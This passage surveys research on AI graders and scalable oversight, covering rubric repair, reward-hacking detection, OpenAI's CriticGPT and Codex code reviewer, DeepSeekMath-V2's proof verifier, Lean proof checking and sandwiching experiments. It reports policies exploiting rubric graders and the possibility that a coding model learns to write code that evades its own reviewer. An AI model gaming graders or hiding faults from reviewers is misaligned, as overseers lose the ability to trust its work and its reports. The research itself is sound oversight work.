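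Another remedy is to repair the rubric before training starts. In *RubricArmor*, one AI model writes a bad answer that satisfies every criterion, a second confirms that the answer is bad, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. For example, a rubric that only checks whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France would give full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia, so the repair adds a check for that error. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other methods. The method can only fix flaws that the second model is able to recognise.

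*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One question demanded an exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents reported no prevention trials. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model treated the lack of trials as a probability of zero. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer saying that the documents support no estimate scored 36.

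Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 such tasks, and an attacking model then tried to beat each rubric with an answer the evidence didn't support. It succeeded on 8% of tasks against the best rubric writer, Claude Opus 5, and on 26% against the worst, GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 especially difficult tasks, its success rate ranged from 36% to 98%. It never succeeded on those 45 tasks against rubrics that followed the researchers' statement of what the evidence allowed, so sound rubrics were possible for these tasks. A general instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the attack's success rate against Opus 5's rubrics from 36% to 22%, though a difference that size could be due to chance.

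These percentages also depend on which model judges whether an answer is dishonest. Qin and colleagues kept one set of 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only the judge. The success rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5 as the judge, 67% with a Gemini model and 76% with a GPT-5.6 model. All three had the same written definition of dishonesty, and the researchers could not say which was the most accurate.

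At least one developer has added a second grader during training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), when the model's code passed the tests, another AI judge examined both the code and the tests for signs of reward hacking. Code it classified as a successful hack received no reward. This stops the model from being rewarded for any trick the second judge recognises, but a model can learn tricks that a stronger judge misses, as Liu and colleagues' policy did.

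### Detection without a stronger grader

Researchers found most of these failures because they had a better reference than the grader. Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel, Yang and colleagues used Sonnet, and Wang and colleagues knew the clean score because they had added the bias themselves. When GPT-OSS-120B failed as a reference, people read the answers instead. A developer training its strongest model may have no better model to use as a reference, and if the work is difficult enough, people may not find the problem by reading the answers either.

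Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that some exploitation can be detected without clean scores. They built an AI agent that read the training records, including the questions, answers, rubrics and biased training scores, and compared early answers with late ones. It detected exploitation in all six affected runs, and its best version dated the start to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. However, the planted features were easy to spot in the text. A gradual increase in plausible false claims would be much harder to notice without knowing the subject.

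Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside grader at all. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write ten answers to each question, and calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

gap = average per token of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question, rubric)]

The gap is usually negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write if it could see it. In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training. But it measures only how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric is bad, and the researchers knew that it worked because they could compare it with the panel's score.

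### Better graders and the strongest model

Many of these graders were more capable than the policies they trained, but the policies exploited them anyway. So a grader's strength relative to the policy matters less than the sceptics assume. This gives the first-step view little support, however, because grading got worse here even on medical questions that physicians could have marked. Shlegeris's version is also hard to defend if a grader matches a careful human check for only the first 200 steps.

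Defenders of the first-step view can reply that better graders measurably reduced the problem. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the exploitation rate did not trend upward, and the policy kept nearly all of its HealthBench gain. Overall quality, judged without a rubric, fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* cites work on creative writing in which the grader's size mattered most, even when the grader was already far larger than the policy. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which graders that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while graders that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

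This is a good reason to use the best grader available, and a developer can follow that advice for every model except its strongest. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) argues that larger or more varied graders don't restore reliable supervision if they have no reference answer and checking an answer is harder than producing a plausible one. The danger is greatest when the policy is near the limit of its ability, because many of its answers are then wrong. The paper recommends that the grader commit to its own answer before using the policy's. This should help with problems the grader can solve, but a developer's strongest model also needs training on problems no available grader can solve.

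Occasional checks by a reliable source, which Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016, might solve this problem. *Checking the Checkers* describes a similar test on arithmetic tasks, in which a correct checker periodically replaced a faulty one. When the fault had only stalled learning, a correct check on every tenth training step was enough to restart it. When the fault made performance collapse, preventing the collapse took a correct check on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the feature that the faulty checker rewarded. A developer can easily provide that many correct checks in arithmetic, but not where each one takes an expert several days.

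## OpenAI's code critics and code reviewers

Most graders send their scores straight to a training algorithm. OpenAI has also trained models that describe faults in code to a person, who then decides whether the faults are real. Researchers can therefore compare how well people judge code with and without a model's help.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained an early model of this kind, CriticGPT. CriticGPT was a version of GPT-4 that read a question and ChatGPT's answer and wrote comments on particular passages. In one example, a user wanted a Python function that would open files only if they were inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT commented that someone could get round this by giving another folder a similar name. A file in "/safedir2", for instance, would pass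 the check.

### Planting bugs to train a critic

Training a critic requires knowing which of its comments are right. The contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers often couldn't tell, because a comment might make an obscure claim or leave out a serious fault that the contractors hadn't noticed either. So the researchers had contractors add subtle bugs to code ChatGPT had written, then describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also ran an existing critic on the code three times and were supposed to confirm that it missed the bug at least once. The researchers didn't enforce this requirement strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

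The same contractor then compared three model-written critiques with their own description and rated each from 1 to 7 on several points, including whether it caught the planted bug and whether it reported problems that didn't exist. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that scored higher on the reward model. Contractors agreed with each other much more often when they could refer to a description of a planted bug. Critics trained without planted bugs did far worse in automated tests.

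A critic can catch more bugs simply by making more comments, but more of those comments will be wrong. The researchers controlled this trade-off with a search that produced 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages commented on

A larger bonus favours longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would give the best training labels. To find out, they would have had to collect labels and train a separate policy at each setting, which was too expensive.

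OpenAI also trained classifiers to judge whether code had been tampered with, without pointing to a fault. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A grader that returns only a verdict may therefore miss faults that a similar model would find if asked to name them.

### What CriticGPT did for people's reviews

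The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who trained ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. CriticGPT still caught many more of the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason was that people working alone made fewer comments. Some also didn't know the software libraries involved, and some of the bugs were hard to spot.

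CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs, so that test favoured it. A fairer test used real ChatGPT answers in which an earlier contractor had found a bug. Other contractors compared critiques of these answers without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's in 62.8% of comparisons, and a critique by a person using CriticGPT to one by an unaided person in 60.4%. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), describes the second result as people with help outperforming those without it 60% of the time. The figure measures only how often contractors preferred the assisted critique, but this wording makes it easy to misread as a gain in accuracy.

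The two percentages are too close to show whether adding a person to CriticGPT improved the critiques overall. But people using CriticGPT reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone, and wrote more complete critiques than people working alone. They commonly deleted some of its comments and less often added their own, so much of their contribution was filtering.

CriticGPT also found faults in real training data that people had approved. The researchers ran it on a large set of ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison is uneven, because the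 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Critiques can also mislead people, and OpenAI acknowledged that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about bugs that didn't exist.

None of these experiments compared people's verdicts with ground truth, so none shows that people became more accurate. An appendix to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* describes an experiment that did make this comparison. For hard competition problems, the researchers found pairs of model-written programs in which one passed all the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to say which was correct, with or without critiques, and could not run the code. Those with critiques did slightly better on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The paper calls the results "broadly negative". In a talk a month later, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning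 from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) called the experiment "the real test" and its result "a resounding 'maybe'". He considered it inconclusive because the measurements were so noisy, and hoped that a stronger critic would show a clearer effect.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing power. ChatGPT rarely solved problems this hard, so the researchers generated many programs to get one that passed, but the critic had only one attempt at each critique. If they are right, the result is weak evidence of what a critic could do with an amount of computing power closer to what ChatGPT used.

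### From short answers to whole repositories

CriticGPT read short pieces of code and couldn't open other files. Trębacz, who had worked on it, later helped build a reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reviews pull requests, proposed changes that a software team checks before adding them to its code.

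Most earlier systems read only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. That is fast, but a change can look correct by itself and still break something in another file that depends on it. The Codex reviewer can read all of a project's code and run it. OpenAI found that these abilities helped GPT-5 catch more critical faults and raise fewer false alarms, and that training the model specifically for code review improved it further.

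OpenAI used the reviewer on every internal pull request, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 external ones a day. At half an hour each, reviewing the external ones by hand would take more than 6,000 people working full time, though the work is spread over many companies that have their own engineers. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive.

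The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to an edit, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written changes. An edit is only a rough sign that a comment was right, because authors sometimes follow bad advice or ignore good advice. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz recalls several comments that seemed wrong at first, and that a less patient author would have dismissed, but that turned out to be right after an hour of investigation.

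### When a comment is worth making

A reviewer that raises too many false alarms is soon ignored. Trębacz and colleagues therefore accepted that theirs would miss some faults in return for comments that engineers could trust. They express the aim as a formula for the value of a comment:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment is 80% likely to be right and would save five hours of repairs if it is. Checking it takes 20 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 30 minutes, including time spent on unnecessary changes. The comment's expected value is (0.8 × 300) − 20 − (0.2 × 30) = 214 minutes saved, so the reviewer should make it. A comment about a typo in a private notebook may not be worth reading, even if it is certain to be right.

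The formula treats human attention as the scarce resource, as Shlegeris does. Suppose a comment has an even chance of being right, would save two hours and takes an hour to check. With the same penalty for a false alarm, its value is 60 − 60 − 15 = −15 minutes, so the reviewer should not make it. The harder a fault is to confirm, the more damage it must be able to cause before the reviewer should mention it. This is a sensible way to use engineers' time, but it removes some comments about the faults people most need help with. Teams can instruct the reviewer to report more, but it will then raise more false alarms.

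### The reviewer's computing budget

Trębacz and colleagues argue that finding a fault in a code change can take less computing than writing the change. The author may have to search through many possible solutions, while the reviewer needs only one good reason why the proposed one fails.

To test this, they collected comments that an earlier AI reviewer had made and people had confirmed were correct. They then gave the newer reviewer different amounts of compute to review the same code, and measured its recall, the share of these known faults that it found. With a small fraction of the compute that the code's author had used, it found a large share of the serious faults. Extra compute mostly helped it judge how sure to be and raise fewer false alarms.

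The reviewer did consistently better on human-written code than on code written by Codex. When the researchers cut its budget, its recall also fell faster on Codex's code. The low-budget checking that makes the method attractive is therefore less reliable on AI-written code, which is the kind growing fastest.

The test could contain only faults that people already knew about. If the reviewer used its extra time to find a new one, the researchers couldn't tell whether it was right without asking a person. Since an earlier AI reviewer had reported these faults, the test also favoured the kinds of fault such models tend to notice. A fault that both reviewers missed could not lower the score. High recall on this test shows that the reviewer can find again, at low cost, faults that people and an earlier model had found together.

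### When reviewer and author are the same model

Codex uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. OpenAI expects the two abilities to improve together, which answers the worry that the writer will become too capable for its reviewer to check. But the reviewer may also share the writer's blind spots and approve its bugs.

In her talk, Trębacz also raised the possibility that the model learns to write code that avoids its own checks. OpenAI has no clean way to measure this, so it compares how often comments on Codex's code and on human code lead to edits. Trębacz and colleagues conclude from the 46% and 53% that the reviewer remains "similarly effective" on both. However, the edit rate depends only on the comments the reviewer makes, so a fault that Codex has hidden from its own reviewer doesn't affect it. The lower recall on Codex's code is more direct evidence of a difference,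 though it might only mean Codex's mistakes are subtler than people's.

OpenAI has also seen fewer code changes need a bug fix after engineers accepted them. This measure does include missed faults, if somebody later notices them. OpenAI gave no figure for the decline, and other tools and models changed over the same period.

### The training grader is a different grader

These figures describe the reviewer that engineers use. A separate grader scores Codex's code during training, and Trębacz and colleagues explain why OpenAI keeps the two apart.

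| | Grader used in training | Reviewer that engineers use |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Catch as many mistakes as possible | Make comments that are worth reading |
| False alarms | Acceptable | Costly, because engineers stop paying attention |
| Information about the task | Extra details, so it need not guess what the developer wanted | Often incomplete instructions |

OpenAI's training grader is deliberately strict, whereas rubric graders tend to accept answers they should reject. A strict grader will sometimes mark down good code, but it is less likely to reward faulty code. Strictness also has risks in training. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a policy trained too hard against a grader may learn overly cautious or stylised habits, which could also make its reviews worse if one system did both jobs.

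This separation limits what the deployment figures can prove about production training. When an engineer fixes a bug after reading a comment, that supports the reviewer's judgement in ordinary use, but it doesn't show how often the training grader was right or what Codex learned from the grader's mistakes. OpenAI says it monitors how well the reviewer grades Codex's code, but it has published no accuracy figures for the training grader.

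The two systems may still influence each other. Trębacz said that engineers' reactions and edits could give extra training signals for recursive reward modelling. Training would then depend partly on what people decided after reading an AI's comments. OpenAI had a simpler plan for critics like CriticGPT, and in June 2024 it was beginning to give them to the people who labelled ChatGPT's training data.

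### Review without a person

*Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) reports that the number of pull requests at OpenAI more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and July 2026. Individual tasks are growing too. Requests for work that would take a person eight hours or more rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI figures reported by The Next Web.

Some teams have responded by taking people out of routine review. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that grew from three engineers to seven and built a product of about a million lines in five months without writing any code by hand. That is nearly 10,000 lines per working day. People may review pull requests but don't have to, and AI agents do almost all of the reviewing. Codex checks its own change, has other agents review it, and revises it until they all approve.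 The engineers decide what to build and judge whether the finished product works.

Repeated review helps less when the reviewers are alike. Two reviewers that each miss 30% of faults would together miss 9% if their misses were unrelated, but 30% if they always missed the same faults. Revising until every reviewer approves also favours faults the reviewers can't detect, much as training does, although revising doesn't change the model's parameters.

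Elsewhere at OpenAI, every pull request has to pass an AI security scan, and the system automatically blocks any change that the scan flags. 龙 reports this in *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*, based on an interview with Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex and a co-author of the 2025 account. A mistaken block only wastes an engineer's time, so automatic blocking takes less trust than relying on an AI to approve changes, as Lopopolo's team does.

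### What people could have checked

Sottiaux calls OpenAI's review models superhuman at judging correctness and security. His example is a logical error that takes a human reviewer hours to find. Once the model has pointed to the error, a person can usually confirm it much faster. This is the kind of oversight Shlegeris wants, which gets better judgements from a given amount of human time. It doesn't meet the 2022 definition because people could have judged each change unaided, even though no team could have spent that long on every change.

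OpenAI hired very experienced software engineers to evaluate the reviewer, but Trębacz says they still found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct when the code wasn't theirs. The best judges were usually the people responsible for the code. A project written entirely by agents may have nobody who knows the code that well.

The reviewer's advantages are that it can access the repository, run code and focus on the narrower task of looking for faults. Unlike a reference answer or a physician's rubric, these advantages remain available even when the strongest model in the world wrote the code. People can also add knowledge that the code doesn't contain. In an example from Srikanth, a programmer tidies up the name of an internal message. The program still compiles, but another OpenAI product relies on the old name and would stop receiving the message. The reviewer couldn't tell this from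 the changed line, so the team wrote a rule about it. In OpenAI's tests, such rules raised the share of required findings that the reviewer reported from 58.3% to 98%, but only for problems that somebody already knew to write down.

It is harder to establish that the reviewer can find faults people would have missed. According to OpenAI, Datadog, a software company that uses Codex, tried to test this by reconstructing old pull requests that had contributed to real incidents and running Codex on each. The checks at the time had failed to stop these faults, and the incidents provided ground truth that didn't depend on a reviewer's opinion. But the test can include only faults that eventually caused visible trouble, so it would leave out a security hole that nobody has noticed.

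## DeepSeek's proof grader and research mathematics

The Codex reviewer can run a program to see what it does, but a proof written in ordinary prose has to be read step by step, and one bad step can ruin the whole argument. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a model that learned to write such proofs from an AI grader's scores. Its training is probably the clearest example of the first-step view's progression, in which people check the first grader and each grader then helps train the next.

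In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted to replace the answer keys usually used to score models in mathematical training. A model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and a problem that asks for a proof may have no final number. Models trained on final answers were also poor graders, often declaring proofs valid despite obvious logical flaws. Shao and colleagues concluded that there was no generation–verification gap to exploit for proofs in ordinary language, and set out to create one.

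### Training the grader

The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems from the website Art of Problem Solving and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap got 0. Citing a published result earned no credit unless the model also proved that result.

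The grader applies the same rubric to every problem, without a reference solution. Most rubric training requires someone to know what a good answer to each question contains, but this method doesn't, so in principle it can be applied to problems nobody has solved.

The grader is a language model that first describes the faults it finds in a proof and then gives a score. It trained by reinforcement learning on a simple reward:

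score reward = 1 − |grader's score − expert's score|

If an expert gave a proof 0, the grader earned 1 for also giving it 0, 0.5 for giving it 0.5 and nothing for giving it 1. This reward depended only on the grader's score. If the third step of a proof was wrong, a grader that invented a fault in the seventh step and gave the proof 0 would still have earned the full reward.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader, which they call a meta-verifier. It takes the problem, the proof and the first grader's analysis, and checks whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. They trained it on analyses that experts had scored. They then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's quality score, so that the first grader was no longer rewarded for inventing faults.

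The meta-verifier's average quality score for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs kept out of training, while the first grader predicted experts' scores as accurately as before. But DeepSeek had trained the first grader specifically to raise the meta-verifier's scores, and some of the rubric-trained policies raised their graders' scores without improving. Expert ratings of the analyses would therefore have been much better evidence.

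### Training the prover

The policy, or prover, started from the grader's own parameters, so the grader had no advantage in general ability. The prover wrote a proof and then assessed it in the same format as the grader. Its reward combined the two:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is high when the prover's mark for its own proof is close to the grader's and the faults it describes are real. If the grader gives a proof 0, the prover receives no reward if it rated the proof perfect, but 0.24 if it described the faults accurately. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. Shao and colleagues added the self-assessment score because the prover tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the grader easily found flaws in them.

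OpenAI also rewarded GPT-5 for admitting failure on impossible tasks, but OpenAI knew that any claim of success on those tasks was false. DeepSeek's prover earns the full reward only if its score for its own proof matches the grader's. If the grader misses a real flaw and scores the proof 1, a prover that reports the flaw and gives itself 0 earns 0.76, whereas one that doesn't report it can earn the full 1. The reward therefore encourages honesty only about flaws the grader can detect.

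### Labelling proofs without people

As the prover improved, it wrote flawed proofs whose faults the grader could miss in a single reading. These were the most useful proofs for training a better grader, but somebody had to label them first, and that took experts longer as the errors became subtler. The researchers began by running the grader several times on each proof and giving the reported faults to experts to review. They noticed that judging a reported fault is easier than finding one from scratch, so they automated the judging as well:

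1. The grader writes several independent analyses of the proof.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, several runs of the second grader's task assess whether the fault is real, and the analysis stands only if a majority confirm it.
3. Among the analyses that gave the lowest score, the procedure counts how many still stand. If there are enough, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no reported fault stands, the proof gets a 1.
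5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

Suppose the grader reads a proof 16 times and the threshold in the third step is two. In 13 readings it finds nothing wrong, and in the other three it reports a fatal error and scores the proof 0. If the checks confirm two of those three reports, the proof gets a 0, although a majority vote of the 16 readings would have passed it. The rule makes sense for proofs because one real error is enough to invalidate a proof, no matter how many times the grader missed it.

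The procedure is weakest in the fourth step, which treats a proof as correct if no fault is confirmed. More readings help catch a fault that the grader detects one time in ten. But if the grader never detects the fault, the flawed proof gets a score of 1, no expert sees it, and the next grader is trained to mark such proofs as correct.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human labels entirely. Each round trained the grader first and then the prover, and the next round's grader started from a model that combined the skills of both. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments" in quality checks, but they give no rate of agreement.

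### How experts checked the contest results

Experts also marked the finished model's best proofs from three competitions, so these results don't depend on DeepSeek's grader being right.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit for another | 73.8% |
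| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% (118 of 120) |

The best human score on that Putnam was 90. The model needed a lot of computing to reach these results. For each problem it wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, a total of 4,096 analyses before any revision. It then used the analyses to rewrite the best proofs, producing up to 512 new versions per round for up to 16 rounds, and stopped early if a proof passed all 64 checks.

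The proofs that fully solved a problem passed all 64 checks, and when the model failed to solve one, it usually identified the real faults in its own proof. Grading was considerably more reliable here than in many of the rubric experiments.

Other results in *DeepSeekMath-V2* are weaker evidence. DeepSeek's model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems written in-house, but DeepSeek's grader marked the proofs, and only DeepSeek's model had been trained to score well with that grader. DeepSeek used the same grader to measure how much repeated revision improved proofs of problems shortlisted for the 2024 Olympiad. DeepSeek's experts marked the model's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a public set of 60 problems. The model did better than Google DeepMind's gold-medal system on the easier half and was competitive with it on the harder half.

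### What the automated rounds establish

Supporters of the first-step view can fairly cite this work against the circularity objection. Experts checked the first grader, later graders learned from labels that no person supplied, and experts still agreed with those labels. The grader had no reference solution and was not a stronger model than the prover. Its advantages were training in finding faults and enough computing power to read each proof many times.

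The sceptic can reply that experts could still check the work throughout. The prover trained on the same pool of contest problems in every round, so the errors became harder to find but the subject didn't change. People write these problems for other people to solve within a few hours and for experts to mark. The researchers could trust the automatic labels because experts could check them, and nobody will be able to do that for proofs beyond human understanding. The contest results also don't show how much the last two rounds contributed, since they all come from the finished model.

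This is real progress by Shlegeris's standard, because expert marking had become the bottleneck and the procedure removed it. It doesn't meet the 2022 definition, but it makes the first-step view more plausible, because it shows that one AI grader can train another for at least two rounds without an obvious loss of accuracy. A harder test would use proofs that experts can't readily judge.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

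Many such proofs appeared in research mathematics the following year. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). They came from an unreleased model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Reading the results takes much longer, and a mathematician can usually judge only the papers close to their field.

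In *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), OpenAI presents its model's attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledges that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

A computer program, rather than a reviewer, checked many of the October results. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people generally leave it to software. Lean, the most popular such software among mathematicians, is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) writes that recent advances in AI have made it possible for mathematicians to check their own papers this way.

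Around 45% of the papers in the release have some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. OpenAI counted main results instead, and its figure was 300 among the 719 manuscripts left after the withdrawals, or about 42%, as reported in Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). The Xena post also reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more.

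Readers of the other papers had only the written argument. OpenAI warned that some results without a formal version could have issues, and within a day it withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 14 other papers that needed repairs, which it considers normal for mathematics at this level. As of mid-November, Xena still reported three withdrawals. That is a small share of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code, though this could be partly because few of them had been read closely.

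### Whether an AI grader took part

OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, describes the Lean code, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of computing power and statistics on the problems attempted. It doesn't mention any AI grading of the informal proofs, either to train the model or to choose which proofs to publish. Leech and colleagues add that OpenAI supplied the prompts for only ten of the results.

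The model attempted about 4,000 problems and OpenAI published results on 372, so the results must have been selected somehow. Lean checks can't explain all of the selection, since more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code. OpenAI may have used an AI grader like DeepSeek's for the rest, but people may have chosen the papers, or OpenAI may have relied on the model to report when it had succeeded. The three withdrawn papers passed whatever check there was. Without knowing what it was, nobody can use the release as evidence for or against AI graders.

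An earlier release, OpenAI's ten results from August 2026, was easier to interpret. In a passage thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI explains that people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help and that the model formalised the results afterwards.

### A proof checker compared with an AI grader

Lean applies fixed rules to every step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. An AI grader can accept a flawed proof because its tone is confident or a gap in it looks plausible, but neither affects Lean. The check also works however capable the policy is, because an ordinary program can check a proof that no person could have found or would have the patience to read. So even hard training against a proof checker should mostly produce more valid proofs.

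Shao and colleagues describe correctness as guaranteed once a formal proof compiles, meaning that the proof-checking software accepts it. Xena qualifies this claim, since Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let software accept an invalid proof, and AI models are known to exploit such flaws. Somebody also has to compile the code independently. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and checking it took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

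People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they care about. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would be noticed, since no proof of a false statement would compile. A statement that is accidentally easier than the real theorem would be worse, because a proof could compile and mislead anyone who didn't read the statement closely.

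The effort this takes varies widely. One of OpenAI's October papers proves in 199 pages that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard definition from Lean's mathematical library, which leaves little room for a trick. By contrast, the company Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, all written by AI. The Xena post reports that its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition would presumably have made the theorem false.

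With a proof checker, people judge the statement instead of the proof, and the statement is often much shorter. A mathematician who can read a nine-line statement can rely on its 199-page proof without following the argument. This comes much closer to the 2022 definition than any of the AI graders, because the supervision doesn't weaken when the model knows more than its supervisor. It also works in contests. Seed-Prover, a system that writes formal proofs, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, as many as DeepSeek's model solved in prose.

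Few subjects have a comparable checker, because a checker needs an exactly stated claim and agreed rules for what follows from what. The right dose for a patient depends on facts about the body that can't be derived from axioms, and the claim that a reply was faithful to what a user intended can't be stated exactly. Software comes closest, because a programmer can sometimes prove that a program meets a specification. But somebody still has to write the specification, and a security hole may be something its author never thought to rule out. Even in mathematics, Lean can't check whether a theorem is interesting or whether a paper credits earlier work properly.

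A proof checker could also help test AI graders on work that experts can't readily judge. A developer could have a grader mark informal proofs of research problems, then try to formalise the same proofs and compare the results. If the grader had rejected a sound argument, a successful formalisation would expose the mistake. Wrongly accepted proofs would be harder to catch, because a failed formalisation may mean only that the formalising model wasn't good enough.

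## Experiments in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model

Nobody has reported testing these production graders on tasks with known answers that the human supervisors could not work out themselves. Researchers have built such tests outside production. The researchers need trustworthy answers that they can hide from the supervisor until the end, so they either recruit supervisors who know less than the available experts or use a small model as the supervisor.

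### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed experiments, which researchers call sandwiching, in which a model is better at a task than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model, using any AI help it can find, and the experts judge whether it succeeded. Cotra's example was getting medical advice from GPT-3, an early language model that had been trained on a lot of medical text but tended to write like a random internet user.

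In a sandwiching experiment, the experts must take no part in training, because otherwise the experiment would show only that expert labels work. To test rubric training this way, engineers could write medical rubrics with an AI assistant and train a model on them, and physicians would grade only the final answers.

A commenter on Cotra's post thought that people had faced this problem for centuries without solving it. When a business owner hires a lawyer to draft a contract, neither knows the other's field. The commenter expects the contract to be worse than one written by an owner who understands both the business and the law.

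Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the help of an Anthropic chatbot and 100 others without it. One group had exam questions, from high-school to professional level. The other had questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question, too little time to read a whole story.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
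|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The chatbot alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| A person with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the chatbot, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the chatbot scored higher than the chatbot alone and higher than they did unaided, although it often gave them wrong answers. They found ways to check its answers. Some asked whether each option was true or false and cleared the conversation between questions, so that one reply couldn't influence the next. Others asked for quotations they could look up in the story.

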